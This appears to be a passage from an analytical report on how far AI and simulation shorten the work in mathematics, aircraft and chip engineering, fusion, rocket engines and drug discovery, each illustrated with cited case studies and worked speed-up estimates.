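A network with 10 points does exist. For degree d and diameter k, the same reasoning gives an upper limit of:

1 + d × [1 + (d − 1) + (d − 1)² + … + (d − 1)^(k − 1)]

For larger values, the best known networks are usually far below this limit, leaving a lot of room for better ones. A program can easily check a candidate by starting at each point in turn and counting the steps to all the others. For 10,000 points with 10 links each, that takes about a billion simple operations, which a computer can do in seconds.

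Mathematicians maintain a table of the largest known networks for 126 combinations of degree and diameter. DeBardeleben counted 192 new records in 2026 up to 7 October, or about two every three days. They covered 80 of the 126 combinations, an average of 2.4 each, so some of the new records must have been beaten within months.

The increase coincided with the arrival of much better AI systems for mathematics, but DeBardeleben cautions that this doesn't establish that AI caused it. Reporting in earlier years was incomplete, so the increase may look larger than it was. The count also doesn't measure how much larger the new networks are. Still, the case shows how quickly records can be broken when a computer can both generate candidates and check them exactly.

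### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts from a model it hadn't made public. DeBardeleben reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 open problems, and that the manuscripts fall into 372 groups of related results. If each group answered one problem, the model produced a claimed result for about 9% of the problems. OpenAI says the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its premium service.

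Lean has checked the formal versions of many of the proofs, but OpenAI warns that results without a formal version may contain errors. The collection was one day old when DeBardeleben counted the manuscripts, too soon for other mathematicians to have reviewed most of it. The 722 manuscripts show how much the model can write, but a forecaster shouldn't count them all as established results until that review is done.

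Earlier claims had received different amounts of checking. In May 2026, OpenAI announced a disproof of a well-known conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be the same distance apart, and a group of prominent mathematicians published remarks on it. In August, the company released ten further results with Lean proofs. In September, it claimed to have proved that the equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time, and DeBardeleben still calls this a claimed proof.

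### What still limits games and mathematics

Available computing power limits progress on these tasks. OpenAI used as many as 10,000 AI agents at once on the fluid problem, and OpenAI Five improved between its defeats in 2018 and its victory in 2019 mainly because it had eight times as much training compute. Mathematics can also be harder to learn from than a game. Every game of chess ends with a result, and a slightly larger network in the degree-diameter problem is clear progress. But a failed proof may reveal little about whether the next attempt is close, so nobody can say in advance how much computing a difficult theorem will need.

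People also have to choose the problems. The 4,000 problems that OpenAI used were already clearly stated, as were the 126 combinations in the degree-diameter table. Much of mathematics is finding good definitions and deciding which questions are worth asking, and no program can score that work reliably. More computing may not help much here. DeBardeleben describes a study in which Pal and colleagues ran an idea-generating system for up to 2,000 rounds. After a few hundred, its new concepts stopped moving further from the starting point, though it kept finding new connections between them.

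DeBardeleben expects formalisation, independent review and correction to limit how fast mathematics advances as AI produces more candidate results. If a specialist needs 40 hours to check one manuscript, reviewing all 722 would take about 29,000 hours, or 16 years for one person working full time. A hundred specialists could finish in less than two months, but many of the manuscripts may be in areas that only a few people know well.

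Formal proofs could greatly reduce this work. If reviewers could trust Lean to check the reasoning and needed only two hours to compare each formal statement with the original question, the total would fall to about 1,400 hours. They would need more time to understand the ideas in the proofs well enough to explain them and use them elsewhere.

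## Engineering design, where simulation helps but prototypes must be tested

When a proof passes every check, the mathematician has finished, but an engineer whose design works in a simulator still has to build it. Engineers usually develop a product in five stages:

| Stage | What engineers do | What computation can shorten |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Choose the shape, materials and layout | Most of the work |
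| Simulation | Predict how the design will behave | Almost all of it |
| Prototype | Build a part or the whole machine | Planning, but not casting, machining or printing |
| Test | Run the prototype and measure it | The choice of tests and the analysis |
| Certification | Show a regulator that the product is safe | Paperwork, and any tests the regulator lets a simulation replace |

A failed test sends engineers back to the design, so they may go through the first four stages several times. Suppose each round takes one month of design and simulation and five months of building and testing, and a product needs four rounds. Development then takes 24 months. If AI did the design and simulation instantly, development would take 20 months, which is 1.2 times as fast. If a more accurate simulator cut the number of rounds from four to two, development would take 12 months, which is twice as fast,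 even if the simulator itself ran no faster.

Engineers may report a **solver speed-up**, for a single simulation, or a **design-cycle speed-up**, for the time from a specification to a design ready to build. Customers care about the time to a working product. A surrogate model that takes one second instead of ten hours gives a solver speed-up of 36,000 times, but in the example above it would save at most one month of each six-month round.

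### What computational fluid dynamics calculates

**Computational fluid dynamics (CFD)** simulates moving liquids and gases, such as the air around a wing. The program divides the space around the wing into cells and tracks the mass, momentum and energy in each one. Air that leaves one cell has to enter the next, and its momentum changes only when pressure or friction acts on it. The Navier-Stokes equations express these rules. The program adjusts the flow until every cell satisfies them, then adds up the pressure and friction on the wing's surface to get its lift and drag.

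Turbulence makes a full solution impractical, because the smallest eddies are much smaller than any practical cell. Their size compared with the wing depends on the Reynolds number:

Re = speed × length × density / viscosity

For an airliner at cruising speed, this is about 40 million. As a rule of thumb, the number of cells a program needs to capture every eddy grows as the Reynolds number to the power of 9/4:

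(4 × 10⁷)^(9/4) ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁷

For comparison, *Validation and Minimizing CFD Uncertainty for Commercial Aircraft Applications* (Tinoco, 2009) describes calculations at Boeing with up to 31 million cells, about four billion times fewer.

Engineers therefore usually calculate an average flow and approximate the effect of the eddies with a **turbulence model**, a set of formulas that researchers have adjusted to fit measurements. These models work well when the air follows the wing smoothly, as in normal cruising flight, but are less reliable when the air separates from the surface, as it can in a steep dive or near a stall. A surrogate trained on such simulations reproduces the turbulence model's errors.

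### How Boeing reduced its wind-tunnel tests

According to a chart that Tinoco presented, Boeing tested 77 wings in wind tunnels for the 767, which first flew in 1981, but only 11 for the 787, which first flew in 2009. The company's press releases give lower numbers for the older aircraft. Boeing (2003) said it had tested more than 50 wing configurations for the 767 and expected to test no more than a dozen for the 787, then called the 7E7. Boeing (2004) said it had tested as many as 60 wing designs in the past. The company may have counted small variations differently each time. Even the lowest figure for the 767 is more than four times the number for the 787.

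Simulations replaced many of these tests. A version of the chart from Boeing (2008) shows the number of CFD runs rising to 60 times its starting level. Avoiding tests also saved Boeing money. Tests of how an engine fits on the aircraft cost $150,000 per configuration, according to Boeing slides hosted by NITRD, a US government computing research programme.

But the number of wings doesn't show how much time Boeing saved. The heading of Tinoco's chart puts the reduction in wind-tunnel testing for this part of the design at only 50%. The chart also gives 11 wings for an earlier aircraft, so the number had stopped falling before the 787.

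Boeing took longer to deliver the 787 than the 767. It launched the 767 programme in 1978 and delivered the first aircraft about four years later, in 1982. The 787 took more than seven years, from 2004 to 2011. Much of the delay came from problems with its new composite structure and its suppliers, which better wing simulations couldn't have prevented. The 787 was also a more ambitious aircraft, and nobody knows how long it would have taken without computational fluid dynamics (CFD), so the comparison doesn't show how much time CFD saved.

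### What engineers still learn from wind tunnels

Boeing's engineers trust CFD more to compare designs than to predict the exact drag of one design. Tinoco shows cases in which two programs predicted different drag for the same wing but almost the same change in drag when the wing's shape changed, which is enough to choose between two wings. The engineers also used a simpler program for tens of thousands of cases a year and a more detailed one for thousands.

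Even these comparisons can go wrong. In 2006, several teams predicted how much a small fairing (a smooth cover where the wing meets the body) would change an aircraft's drag. Their programs had all passed earlier validation, but the predictions varied widely. Some programs predicted a large region of separated air near the fairing, with unrealistic pressures on the wing. When Boeing's engineers left those results out, the rest mostly agreed. NASA tested the design more than a year later, in October 2007, and its measurements confirmed the remaining predictions.

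Wind tunnel measurements can also be misleading. A CFD team at Boeing spent nearly a year trying to match the measured position of a shock wave on a wing, but the position was so sensitive to the air's speed and angle that repeated tunnel tests gave different results. Wind tunnel tests also use small models, often at a much lower Reynolds number than in real flight, and the tunnel's walls and supports disturb the air. In one example from Tinoco, engineers used CFD to estimate how results at a Reynolds number of 3 million would change at 40 million. Besides checking its simulations against experiments, Boeing therefore uses simulations to correct experimental results.

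### Certification by analysis

Before an airline can carry passengers in a new type of aircraft, the manufacturer has to show a regulator that the aircraft meets safety rules. **Certification by analysis** means using simulation in place of some of the required tests.

These tests can be severe. Aerospace America, a magazine for aerospace engineers, gives the example of a wing that must withstand 2.5 times the force of gravity, with a safety margin that raises the load to 3.75 times. The manufacturer puts the aircraft in a rig and pulls on the wings with cables up to that load, then keeps pulling until the wings snap. Flight tests can be dangerous. A Gulfstream G650 crashed during a test in 2011, killing four people, after the company had overestimated the angle at which the wing would stall close to the ground. The G650 received its certificate in September 2012, about a year late. A good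 simulation might make such tests safer, but the engineers' wrong prediction contributed to the G650 crash.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) lets manufacturers propose how they will show that an aircraft meets the rules, and it can accept or reject the proposal. In this process, described in EASA's *Additional information and links* (2026), the manufacturer submits test plans and analyses. In a conference session on composite structures, EASA acknowledged that certification by analysis can save time and money, but said that it must not make aircraft less safe. The agency wanted the discussion to focus on new structures that resemble older ones, where earlier tests support the computer models.

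This helps a manufacturer modifying an existing wing more than one trying to certify an unusual shape found by AI. Even modified aircraft need a lot of flight testing. In 2026, Boeing said it had completed more than 80% of flight testing for two new versions of the 737 MAX and hoped to certify them by the end of the year, according to CAPA's *EASA making 'very good progress' on validating 737 MAX 10*. The larger of the two, the MAX 10, first flew in June 2021. Design changes and closer scrutiny after two fatal crashes of an earlier MAX account for some of that time.

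Engineers can also use a test to make a simulation more reliable. *Accelerating Aircraft Verification and Certification* describes how to combine simulations with vibration measurements from a full-size F-16 on the ground. The aim is to show that the aircraft won't experience flutter, a vibration that draws energy from the passing air and can destroy a wing. Such methods could reduce the time spent on flight tests, but engineers need a complete aircraft before they can measure its vibrations.

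The US Federal Aviation Administration announced on 25 June 2026 that it would start rewriting its rules for large aircraft, as AeroXplorer's *FAA Moves to Accelerate Aircraft Certification With New Rule Proposal* (2026) reports. The agency wants manufacturers to need fewer special conditions and exemptions. This could shorten the wait for certification, but it wouldn't necessarily let simulations replace more tests. Duraisamy guesses that AI can accelerate only 30% of the work in commercial aviation. That share depends partly on what regulators accept, so it could rise if they come to trust simulations more.

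### Why software can check a chip's logic but can't make the chip

A chip's logic follows exact rules, much like a game. For example, one common component outputs a 1 only if both of its inputs are 1. Engineers can therefore simulate a whole processor before anyone makes it.

Chip engineers can't test every input. A circuit that multiplies two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, and testing a billion of them a second would take about 10²² years. Engineers instead test a sample and use programs that can prove that important parts of the circuit work for every input. To predict how long signals take to travel and how hot the chip gets, they use approximate physical models that the factory has fitted to measurements.

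The factory then builds the chip in layers and must finish each one before starting the next. An advanced chip requires hundreds of steps, often more than a thousand, and usually takes around three months or longer to make. The factory can make thousands of chips at once, but the first one still takes just as long. If engineers find a serious mistake in the finished chip, they may have to correct the design and wait months for another.

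### The dispute over AlphaChip

AlphaChip is a Google system for **macro placement**, the job of deciding where to put a chip's large blocks, such as its memory. It works in four steps:

1. The program divides the chip's surface into a grid.
2. A neural network places the large blocks on the grid one at a time.
3. Another program arranges groups of smaller components around them.
4. The program scores the layout, and the network learns from the score.

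The score combines the estimated total wire length with measures of how crowded the components and wires are. It is a quick substitute for the chip's true speed and power use, which engineers can estimate well only after completing the detailed layout. The network gets no score until it has placed every block, so it needs a lot of practice. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) points out that a good layout also depends on factors such as power delivery, and argues that a program could learn what to aim for from human experts' layouts.

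In 2021, Google's researchers claimed in *Nature* that their method, AlphaChip, took less than six hours to produce chip layouts at least as good as those by people on all the main measures. They also said it saved thousands of hours of human effort for each new generation of Google's AI chips, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Google DeepMind publishes paper refuting criticism of AI chip design platform AlphaChip*. Google has used 10 of AlphaChip's layouts in one generation of its AI chips, 15 in the next and 25 in the one after that, according to *That Chip Has Sailed* by AlphaChip's developers Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024).

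Other researchers doubted that AlphaChip was better than older methods. One older method, **simulated annealing**, makes random changes to a layout and keeps those that improve the score. To avoid getting stuck, it also accepts some changes that make the score worse, but it does this less often as it runs. A 2023 study found that simulated annealing generally did better than AlphaChip.

Goldie and colleagues replied that the critics hadn't run the method properly. The critics had skipped pre-training, in which AlphaChip trains on other chips first, and had used 26 programs to gather experience instead of 512. They had also stopped some of the training too early and tested the system on older types of chip. On one processor, AlphaChip needed 48 hours without pre-training to get close to the result it could produce in 6 hours with pre-training. Nature investigated the complaints and published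 an addendum to the paper in 2024, which Goldie and colleagues regard as upholding their work.

The critics then repeated their tests to try to address these objections. In *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023, revised in late 2025), Cheng, Kahng and colleagues used the pre-trained version of AlphaChip that Google released in August 2024. They doubled the recommended amount of training, added more modern chip designs and used 256 programs to gather experience. This is still half of Google's number, but they cite Google's own researchers to argue that using fewer slows training without worsening the result. Simulated annealing and human experts still beat AlphaChip and used far less computing.

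This is better evidence than the first study, because it answers most of Google's objections and outsiders can check the data. AlphaChip may still do better inside Google, where it can train on private designs. Goldie and colleagues say that in a blind internal comparison in 2020, AlphaChip beat one commercial program on 13 layouts and lost on 4, and beat another on 15 and lost on 1. They say the programs' licences forbid publishing a comparison. Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, asked Google for benchmark results, but the company didn't provide them.

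Neither side appears to have measured how much sooner AlphaChip gets a chip to customers. Google claims to save thousands of hours, but these are hours of labour, which several people could have worked at the same time. In Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design*, the chip company MediaTek praises the gain in efficiency without giving a figure.

Judging by Google's dates, faster placement seems to save only a small part of the time needed to develop a chip. Google sent the design of its Trillium chip to the factory in October 2022 and announced the chip in May 2024. Faster placement couldn't have shortened those 19 months, which covered manufacturing, testing and preparing the chip for use in data centres. Suppose a chip takes 36 months from start to finish, and placement holds up the project for two of them. If AI did the placement in an afternoon, the project would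 be only about 1.06 times faster.

### The National Ignition Facility

The National Ignition Facility (NIF) in California uses lasers to make hydrogen atoms fuse. Its 192 beams heat the inside of a small metal cylinder, which gives off X-rays. The X-rays blast away the outer layer of a capsule a few millimetres across, and this drives the rest inwards. If the hydrogen inside gets hot and dense enough, it fuses and releases energy. **Ignition** here means that fusion releases more energy than the lasers delivered.

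A laser fusion shot lasts only billionths of a second, so the length of an experiment depends on how long it takes to make a nearly perfect capsule, prepare the lasers and analyze the results.

NIF opened in 2009, and its scientists aimed to achieve ignition by the end of September 2012 because their first simulations suggested the design would work. But the fusion output was far lower than predicted. Measurements showed that the capsules didn't collapse evenly and that some of the capsule material mixed with the fuel and cooled it. The scientists knew much of the physics, but their simulations didn't represent these flaws well enough. The University of Rochester, which runs another fusion laser, attributes such gaps between simulation and experiment to the complexity of the physics and the limits of the measurements.

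Over the following years, the scientists changed the timing of the laser pulse, the shape of the cylinder and the material of the capsule, and used the results of each series of shots to plan the next. In August 2021, a shot released about 1.35 megajoules (MJ) of energy from 1.9 MJ of laser light. When they tried to repeat it, the best attempt released only about half as much. Close to ignition, a tiny defect in the capsule can cause two shots with the same design to have very different results.

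The next attempt used a slightly thicker capsule and more laser energy. On 5 December 2022, it released 3.15 MJ of fusion energy from about 2.1 MJ of laser light, the first ignition achieved in a laboratory.

This time, a team at NIF had forecast that the shot had a good chance of success. *Deep learning for physics*, a conference abstract from 2018, sets out the basic method, which is to train a neural network on simulations and then correct it with experimental data. To turn this into a probability, the team also had to estimate how much the flaws would vary from one shot to the next:

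1. Simulate many shots with different designs and flaws, and train a surrogate model on the results.
2. Use measurements from earlier shots to work out which flaws are realistic and how much they vary.
3. Apply many possible combinations of these flaws to the new design, and predict the energy released in each case.
4. Count the share of cases in which the energy released is greater than the laser energy.

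The forecast is the share of cases that pass, so 740 passes out of 1,000 give a forecast of 74%. Gizmodo's *Scientists Taught AI to Predict Nuclear Fusion Success* reports that figure for the model in *Predicting fusion ignition at the National Ignition Facility with physics-informed deep learning* (Spears, Brandon and colleagues, 2025). But Imperial College London's *Predicting fusion ignition*, the abstract for a talk about the same work, puts the forecast a week before the shot at around 50%, far higher than for any earlier design. The team's slides, *Machine Learning Enabled Quantitative Prediction* (Kustowski, Gaffney and colleagues, 2023), describe the predicted probability only as high. The two numbers may come from different versions of the model.

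One success can't show whether 50% or 74% was the better forecast, since ignition would often follow either one. To check the method properly, the team would have to make forecasts for many shots and see whether about three quarters of those given a 74% chance succeeded.

The method needed the surrogate because running the full simulator for every case would have taken far too long. But nobody has shown how many shots the forecasts saved or how much sooner they led to ignition. NIF had already been running for 13 years, and the team couldn't have made the forecast without results from earlier shots. Ignition is also far short of what a power station would need. The lasers draw about 300 MJ from the grid for each shot, roughly a hundred times the energy that fusion released in December 2022.

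### Rocket engines designed by a program

LEAP 71, a company in Dubai, designs rocket engines with a program called Noyron. The program contains rules from physics, engineering and manufacturing, and turns a specification, such as the fuel and the thrust, into a complete shape for a 3D printer. Unlike a language model, it always produces the same design from the same specification. These are the times for four of its engines, with thrust in kilonewtons (kN):

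| Engine | Design and manufacture | Test | Where the times come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 kN | Printing began two weeks after the computer model was ready | Fired for 3.5 and 12 seconds in June 2024 | A reporter at the test |
| Two 20 kN engines | Less than three weeks from specification to first firing | One ran steadily, the other managed a single burn | Company claim |
| 200 kN | 289 hours of printing | Planned for later in 2026 | Company claim |

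TCT Magazine's *Behind the scenes at world first hot fire test* (2024) describes the engine's first test. Josefine Lissner, who founded LEAP71 with Lin Kayser, could generate a design on a laptop in about an hour. LEAP71 changed the fuel two weeks before manufacturing began, and the program redesigned the engine for the new fuel. Airborne Engineering's *LOX/Kerosene engine test for LEAP71* (2024) confirms that the engine fired at Airborne's test site in England.

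Tests that day also revealed problems the program had not predicted. Before lighting the engine, the engineers blew nitrogen through its cooling channels, which were as narrow as 0.8 millimetres. The flow was 13% below target, and the pressure drop was much larger than Noyron had predicted. A second attempt came within about 2% of the target, perhaps because the first had blown out some debris. The engineers also suspected that the printed surfaces were rougher than expected. LEAP 71 said it would change the shape of the channels in later engines. People had also helped with the design. The University of Sheffield, a project partner, says its team gave practical advice while LEAP 71 was developing the program.

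TCT Magazine's *LEAP 71 successfully tests two different 20kN methalox rocket engines* reports the company's claim that it took the larger engines from specification to first firing in less than three weeks. Other companies that use 3D printing have taken much longer. The French company Sirius Space spent two years developing its methane engine before firing it in the summer of 2026, according to Clubic's *Sirius Space allume pour la première fois son moteur STAR-1* (2026). ESA's *Greta rocket engine completes first test campaign* (2026) gives a similar schedule for the next version of a European 5 kN engine. Work on that version began in February 2026, and its test is due at the end of 2027.

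Two years is about 35 times as long as three weeks, but these projects aren't directly comparable. The European team is designing an engine for flight, which has to meet more requirements than a demonstration engine. The three weeks also exclude the years LEAP 71 had spent developing Noyron and testing smaller engines. A fairer comparison would give two teams the same specification and measure how long each took to deliver a flight-ready engine.

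Engineers at the 2024 test also told TCT Magazine that some engines took two months to develop and then waited up to 18 months for a test stand. If AI cut development time to zero, the total in the longest cases would fall from 20 months to 18, a speed-up of about 1.1 times. A second test stand might help such a company far more than better design software.

The 200 kN engine shows how much work can remain after printing. Its customer, Aspire Space (2026), announced in March that the engine was printed in 12 days, on the first attempt. The companies had planned to start firing it in the third quarter, but as of early October they don't appear to have announced a result. Aspire Space hopes to make its first launch in 2030, according to TCT Magazine's *Aspire Space to develop large reusable launch vehicle*. Nobody can yet measure how long this engine will have taken to go from specification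 to working product.

LEAP 71 expects to run hundreds, possibly thousands, of tests on the way to an engine ten times as powerful, which it hopes to fire by 2029 (TCT Magazine's *LEAP 71 commences two development tracks*). It plans to generate the final design as close to the test day as possible, so that the design can use everything the company has learned by then. The Exploration Company, a European space firm, has licensed Noyron so that it can change its designs more quickly between tests. 3D Printing Industry's *LEAP 71 and The Exploration Company Partner to Enhance Design Rocket Engines* reports that every design will still go through the firm's usual checks and tests.

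## Drug discovery before trials in people

Drug companies also alternate between computer models and physical tests, but they understand the human body much less well than engineers understand an aircraft wing. Their researchers begin with a **target**, usually a protein that helps drive a disease, and look for a molecule that changes what it does. Alex Zhavoronkov, chief executive of the AI drug company Insilico Medicine, said in an interview with TD Securities that researchers usually check the target experimentally, then find molecules that disable it, test these in cells and animals, and finally carry out toxicity studies.

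The times in this table come from a model of the industry that researchers at the drug company Eli Lilly published in 2010:

| Stage | What researchers do | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a target | Find a protein that may drive the disease, and test whether blocking it helps | Varies widely |
| Find hits | Screen many molecules for any that affect the target | 1 year |
| Turn hits into leads | Make variants of the hits and keep the most promising | 1.5 years |
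| Improve the leads | Make them stronger, safer and easier for the body to absorb | 2 years |
| Safety studies | Test one molecule in animals and prepare to manufacture it | 1 year |

The molecule that enters the safety studies is the **preclinical candidate**. On these figures, a company that already has a target needs 4.5 years to reach one. In 2026, Insilico Medicine put the typical time for traditional drug discovery at 2.5 to more than 4 years. Neither figure is a good measure of how long projects take today, because the first is old and the second comes from a company that advertises its own speed.

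### What AlphaFold predicts and what it leaves open

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, predicts the shape from the order of the amino acids. In outline, AlphaFold 2, the version that made the system famous, works in four steps:

1. It searches databases for similar proteins, many of them from other species.
2. It looks for pairs of positions that tend to change together during evolution, because these often touch in the folded protein.
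3. A neural network uses these clues to place the atoms.
4. The network gives each part of the structure a confidence score from 0 to 100.

AlphaFold was trained on about 170,000 protein structures. Biologists measured most of these by growing crystals of a protein and firing X-rays at the crystals. This can take months or years, and some proteins never form good crystals. AlphaFold usually predicts a structure in minutes or hours.

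How much this shortens a whole project depends on whether the project would otherwise have had to wait for the structure. If measuring the structure would have taken the first year of a 4.5-year search for a candidate, AlphaFold makes the search about 1.3 times faster. If biologists had already measured it, as they have for many popular targets, AlphaFold saves no time at this step.

Chemists also need to know how tightly a molecule will bind to the target, and binding strength depends exponentially on energy:

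K = e^(E/RT)

Here K measures the binding strength, E is the energy advantage of binding (strictly, the free energy), and RT is about 0.6 kilocalories per mole at body temperature. An error of only 1.4 kilocalories per mole in E makes the predicted strength wrong by a factor of ten. Calculating energies this accurately is difficult for some of the same reasons that calculating band gaps is difficult.

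AlphaFold usually predicts a single shape for a protein, but proteins move, and a drug may fit into a pocket that opens only briefly. The target protein's structure also can't show whether the drug will harm the liver by acting on something else.

AlphaFold 3, a later version, predicts how a protein fits together with other molecules. *Revisiting Structure-Based Filtering for AI-Designed Antibodies* (2026) tests whether these predictions help identify antibodies that bind to their targets. It draws samples containing about 5% binders from 1,935 designed antibodies that laboratories had already tested for binding. Among the 20% of each sample with the highest AlphaFold 3 confidence scores, about 11% were binders.

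If 50 of 1,000 designs bind, a laboratory using this filter would test 200 designs and find about 22 of the binders, compared with 10 if it chose 200 at random. The filter is useful, but it discards more than half of the binders, and almost nine in ten of the designs it keeps don't bind.

Even a perfect prediction of binding would not show whether the target matters in the disease. Companies often get their first evidence about this from published research, which can be wrong. *Managing risks in drug discovery* describes an attempt to reproduce the main findings of 53 landmark cancer studies. The attempt succeeded for only six. A faster search for a drug does not help if the finding behind the choice of target is wrong.

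### Designing proteins that bind to a target

AI can also design new proteins. In a typical method, one program proposes a shape that fits a patch on the target, another finds a sequence of amino acids that should fold into that shape, and a structure predictor checks the result. A laboratory then has to make the protein and test it.

Small designed proteins have often failed. *MoLRSI* (2026) draws on collections of 901,670 such proteins, designed for 14 targets, of which 1,565 (about one in 580) counted as successes.

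*Agent-guided epitope excision enables economical de novo binder design* (2026) describes a more recent attempt. It compares designs guided by a human scientist, by a scientist working with an AI agent, and by an agent alone. In computer checks, the hit rate was 5.1% for the scientist alone and 9.3% for the scientist working with the agent. The agent alone tried more patches on the target but had a lower hit rate than the scientist and agent together.

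These percentages are predictions, and they depend heavily on the settings of the program that makes them. A variant of the combined method appeared to reach 33% on one version of the score and 19% on another.

The researchers then put 5,000 designs through a laboratory test, with 1,250 from each of the three methods and 1,250 from the variant. In this test, sequences that perform well become more common in the mixture over several rounds of selection. The researchers found exact matches for 327 of the designs (6.5%) among the sequences that had become more common. This suggests that these proteins bind, but it doesn't measure how tightly. The 6.5% figure also combines all four groups, so it can't show whether the agent improved on the scientist's choices.

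The 6.5% rate is nearly 40 times the rate in the older collections, but the targets and tests differed, so better design may explain only part of the increase.

Laboratory results can also improve the next set of designs. *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* (2026) reports an experiment with aptamers, short strands of DNA or RNA that bind to a target. An AI system designed about 1,000 aptamers in each round, and its hit rate rose from 0 to 42% over three rounds. The system that learned from laboratory results did better than 12 scores from existing prediction programs, which the researchers tested as possible replacements for the laboratory rounds. But the researchers also gave the AI more specialised tools after the first round, so the laboratory results may not account for all of the improvement.

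### How long one AI company takes to choose a candidate

Insilico Medicine reports 22 preclinical candidates from its own programmes between 2021 and 2024. It says that reaching a candidate took 12 to 18 months on average and that it made and tested 60 to 200 molecules per programme. Fierce Biotech's *Insilico Medicine provides benchmark timelines from its 22 AI-designed drug candidates* gives the average as about 70 molecules and reports that a programme for inflammatory bowel disease took 12 months.

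The speed-up for this stage depends on the comparison:

| Usual time to a candidate | Speed-up if Insilico takes 18 months | If it takes 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 years (Insilico's lower figure) | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| 4 years (near Insilico's upper figure) | 2.7 | 4 |
| 4.5 years (the 2010 model) | 3 | 4.5 |

Insilico chose the programmes as well as the baseline, and may have picked targets that suited its methods. An average time to a candidate leaves out programmes that never produced one. The company also decides when a molecule is good enough to be a candidate, so it could reach one sooner by accepting a worse molecule. Some of its molecules, including rentosertib, have entered trials in patients, which are a better test of their quality.

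By 2026 Insilico had raised its count to 31 candidates, but it still gave a range of 12 to 18 months, even though AI had improved greatly in those years. The range is wide enough to hide some progress, but physical work may also be keeping the time from falling. If each round of making and testing molecules takes six weeks, a 15-month programme has time for about 11 rounds. Designing the molecules instantly would then save only the time chemists spend on design in each round.

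### Why a better test can be worth more than a bigger search

Researchers can't try thousands of molecules in patients, so they choose among them with quicker tests on proteins, cells and animals. A test's **predictive validity** is how closely its ranking of the molecules matches their ranking on a later, more reliable measure, ideally success in patients.

Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, measure predictive validity as a correlation, ρ. A test with ρ = 0 is useless, and one with ρ = 1 ranks every molecule correctly. In their model, each molecule has a test score, Y, and a true quality, R, which both follow bell curves. The company keeps the molecules that score above a threshold y, while only those with quality above r would succeed. The share of its choices that would succeed is:

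P(R ≥ r | Y ≥ y)

Suppose 1% of all molecules would succeed, and the company wants ten to develop further. It can screen 10,000 molecules and keep the best one in 1,000, or screen 100,000 and keep the best one in 10,000. The model then gives these results:

| Correlation with success | Share of choices that succeed, 10,000 screened | 100,000 screened |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| 0.4 | 14% | 21% |
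| 0.5 | 23% | 34% |
| 0.8 | 72% | 91% |

Raising a test's correlation from 0.4 to 0.5 helps slightly more than screening ten times as many molecules. Scannell and Bosley found that a 0.1 increase helped more than a tenfold increase in screening across much of the range they studied. They suspect that most people in drug discovery would consider a 0.1 difference between two tests small, if they could detect it at all.

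Extra screening achieves almost nothing with the worst test in the table. If the company screened 100,000 molecules at the same threshold, it would have 100 leads instead of ten, but about 98 of them would be false.

Adding tests can help, but it also rejects good molecules. In one of Scannell and Bosley's examples, a tenth of all molecules are good and each test has a threshold that a tenth of molecules pass. Using one test with a correlation of 0.9, a company screens 14 molecules for each good one it finds. Using three tests in a row, each with a correlation of 0.6, it screens 70. A second test can make the choices worse if it mostly agrees with the first and is a poor predictor of results in patients.

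Suppose results in mice have a correlation of 0.4 with results in patients, and a surrogate AI model predicts the mouse results with a correlation of 0.8. If the model's errors are unrelated to results in patients, its predictions have a correlation of 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 with those results. The model may be a million times faster than the mouse experiment, but it is a worse test of what will happen in patients. Training it on evidence from people as well might make it a better test.

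Scannell and Bosley wanted to explain **Eroom's law**, the pattern that the number of new drugs approved in the US per billion dollars of research, after inflation, halved about every nine years between 1950 and 2010. Over those 60 years, it fell to about a hundredth of its 1950 level. The name is "Moore" spelled backwards, after Moore's law, which describes the rapid improvement of computer chips.

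Over part of the same period, the number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make each year rose perhaps 800-fold, and DNA sequencing became more than a billion times faster. If drug discovery had depended mainly on the speed of these steps, it should have become much cheaper.

Scannell and Bosley's explanation is that good tests get used less once they have led to effective drugs. For example, killing bacteria in a dish is a fairly good guide to whether an antibiotic will work, so researchers found many effective antibiotics early on. They then had less reason to keep looking, and more of their effort went into diseases without good tests, such as Alzheimer's.

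This hypothesis is plausible, but it is hard to confirm because companies rarely know how well their tests predict success in patients. Other explanations for the decline include stricter regulation and competition from older drugs that already work well. The decline seems to have stopped around 2010. In a 2020 analysis, Scannell and other researchers attributed part of the recovery to better information about targets, such as genetic evidence from patients, which fits the idea that predictive validity matters.

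### Models of whole cells

A simulated cell could become a better test than many of today's, but current "virtual cell" models predict only how the activity of thousands of genes will change when researchers switch a gene on or off, or add a drug. The models learn from experiments in which researchers make these changes to many cells and count the RNA molecules in each one, since active genes produce more RNA.

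Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, compared seven deep-learning models with some very simple methods. In one test, the models predicted the effect of increasing the activity of two genes at once in leukaemia cells. The models learned from data on 100 single genes and 62 pairs, and the test used another 62 pairs.

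The simple method just added the effects of the two genes:

Predicted activity = activity with A + activity with B − normal activity

Suppose a third gene normally has an activity of 5, which rises to 6 with A and to 5.5 with B. The formula adds the two increases and predicts 6.5 with both. All seven models had larger errors than this formula, even though the formula used no data from the pairs.

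The formula can't predict cases where two genes have an unexpected effect together, which are often the ones that interest biologists most. But the deep-learning models were no better at finding these cases than a method that always predicted no change. For single genes that weren't in the training data, none of the models tested consistently beat predicting the average of that data.

The most accurate method for unseen genes was a simple linear model trained on data from similar experiments on another type of cell. So the right measurements helped more than a complicated network did. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues asked the models' developers to check their code, but used only four datasets, all from cells grown in laboratories for many years.

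### The dispute over how to score cell models

Other researchers replied that the usual scores are unfair to deep learning. Suppose a treatment changes 50 of 1,000 genes by 1 unit each. A prediction of no change has a total squared error of 50. A model that finds all 50 changes but is off by 0.25 units on every gene has an error of 1,000 × 0.25² = 62.5. The model scores worse, although it is far more useful to a biologist.

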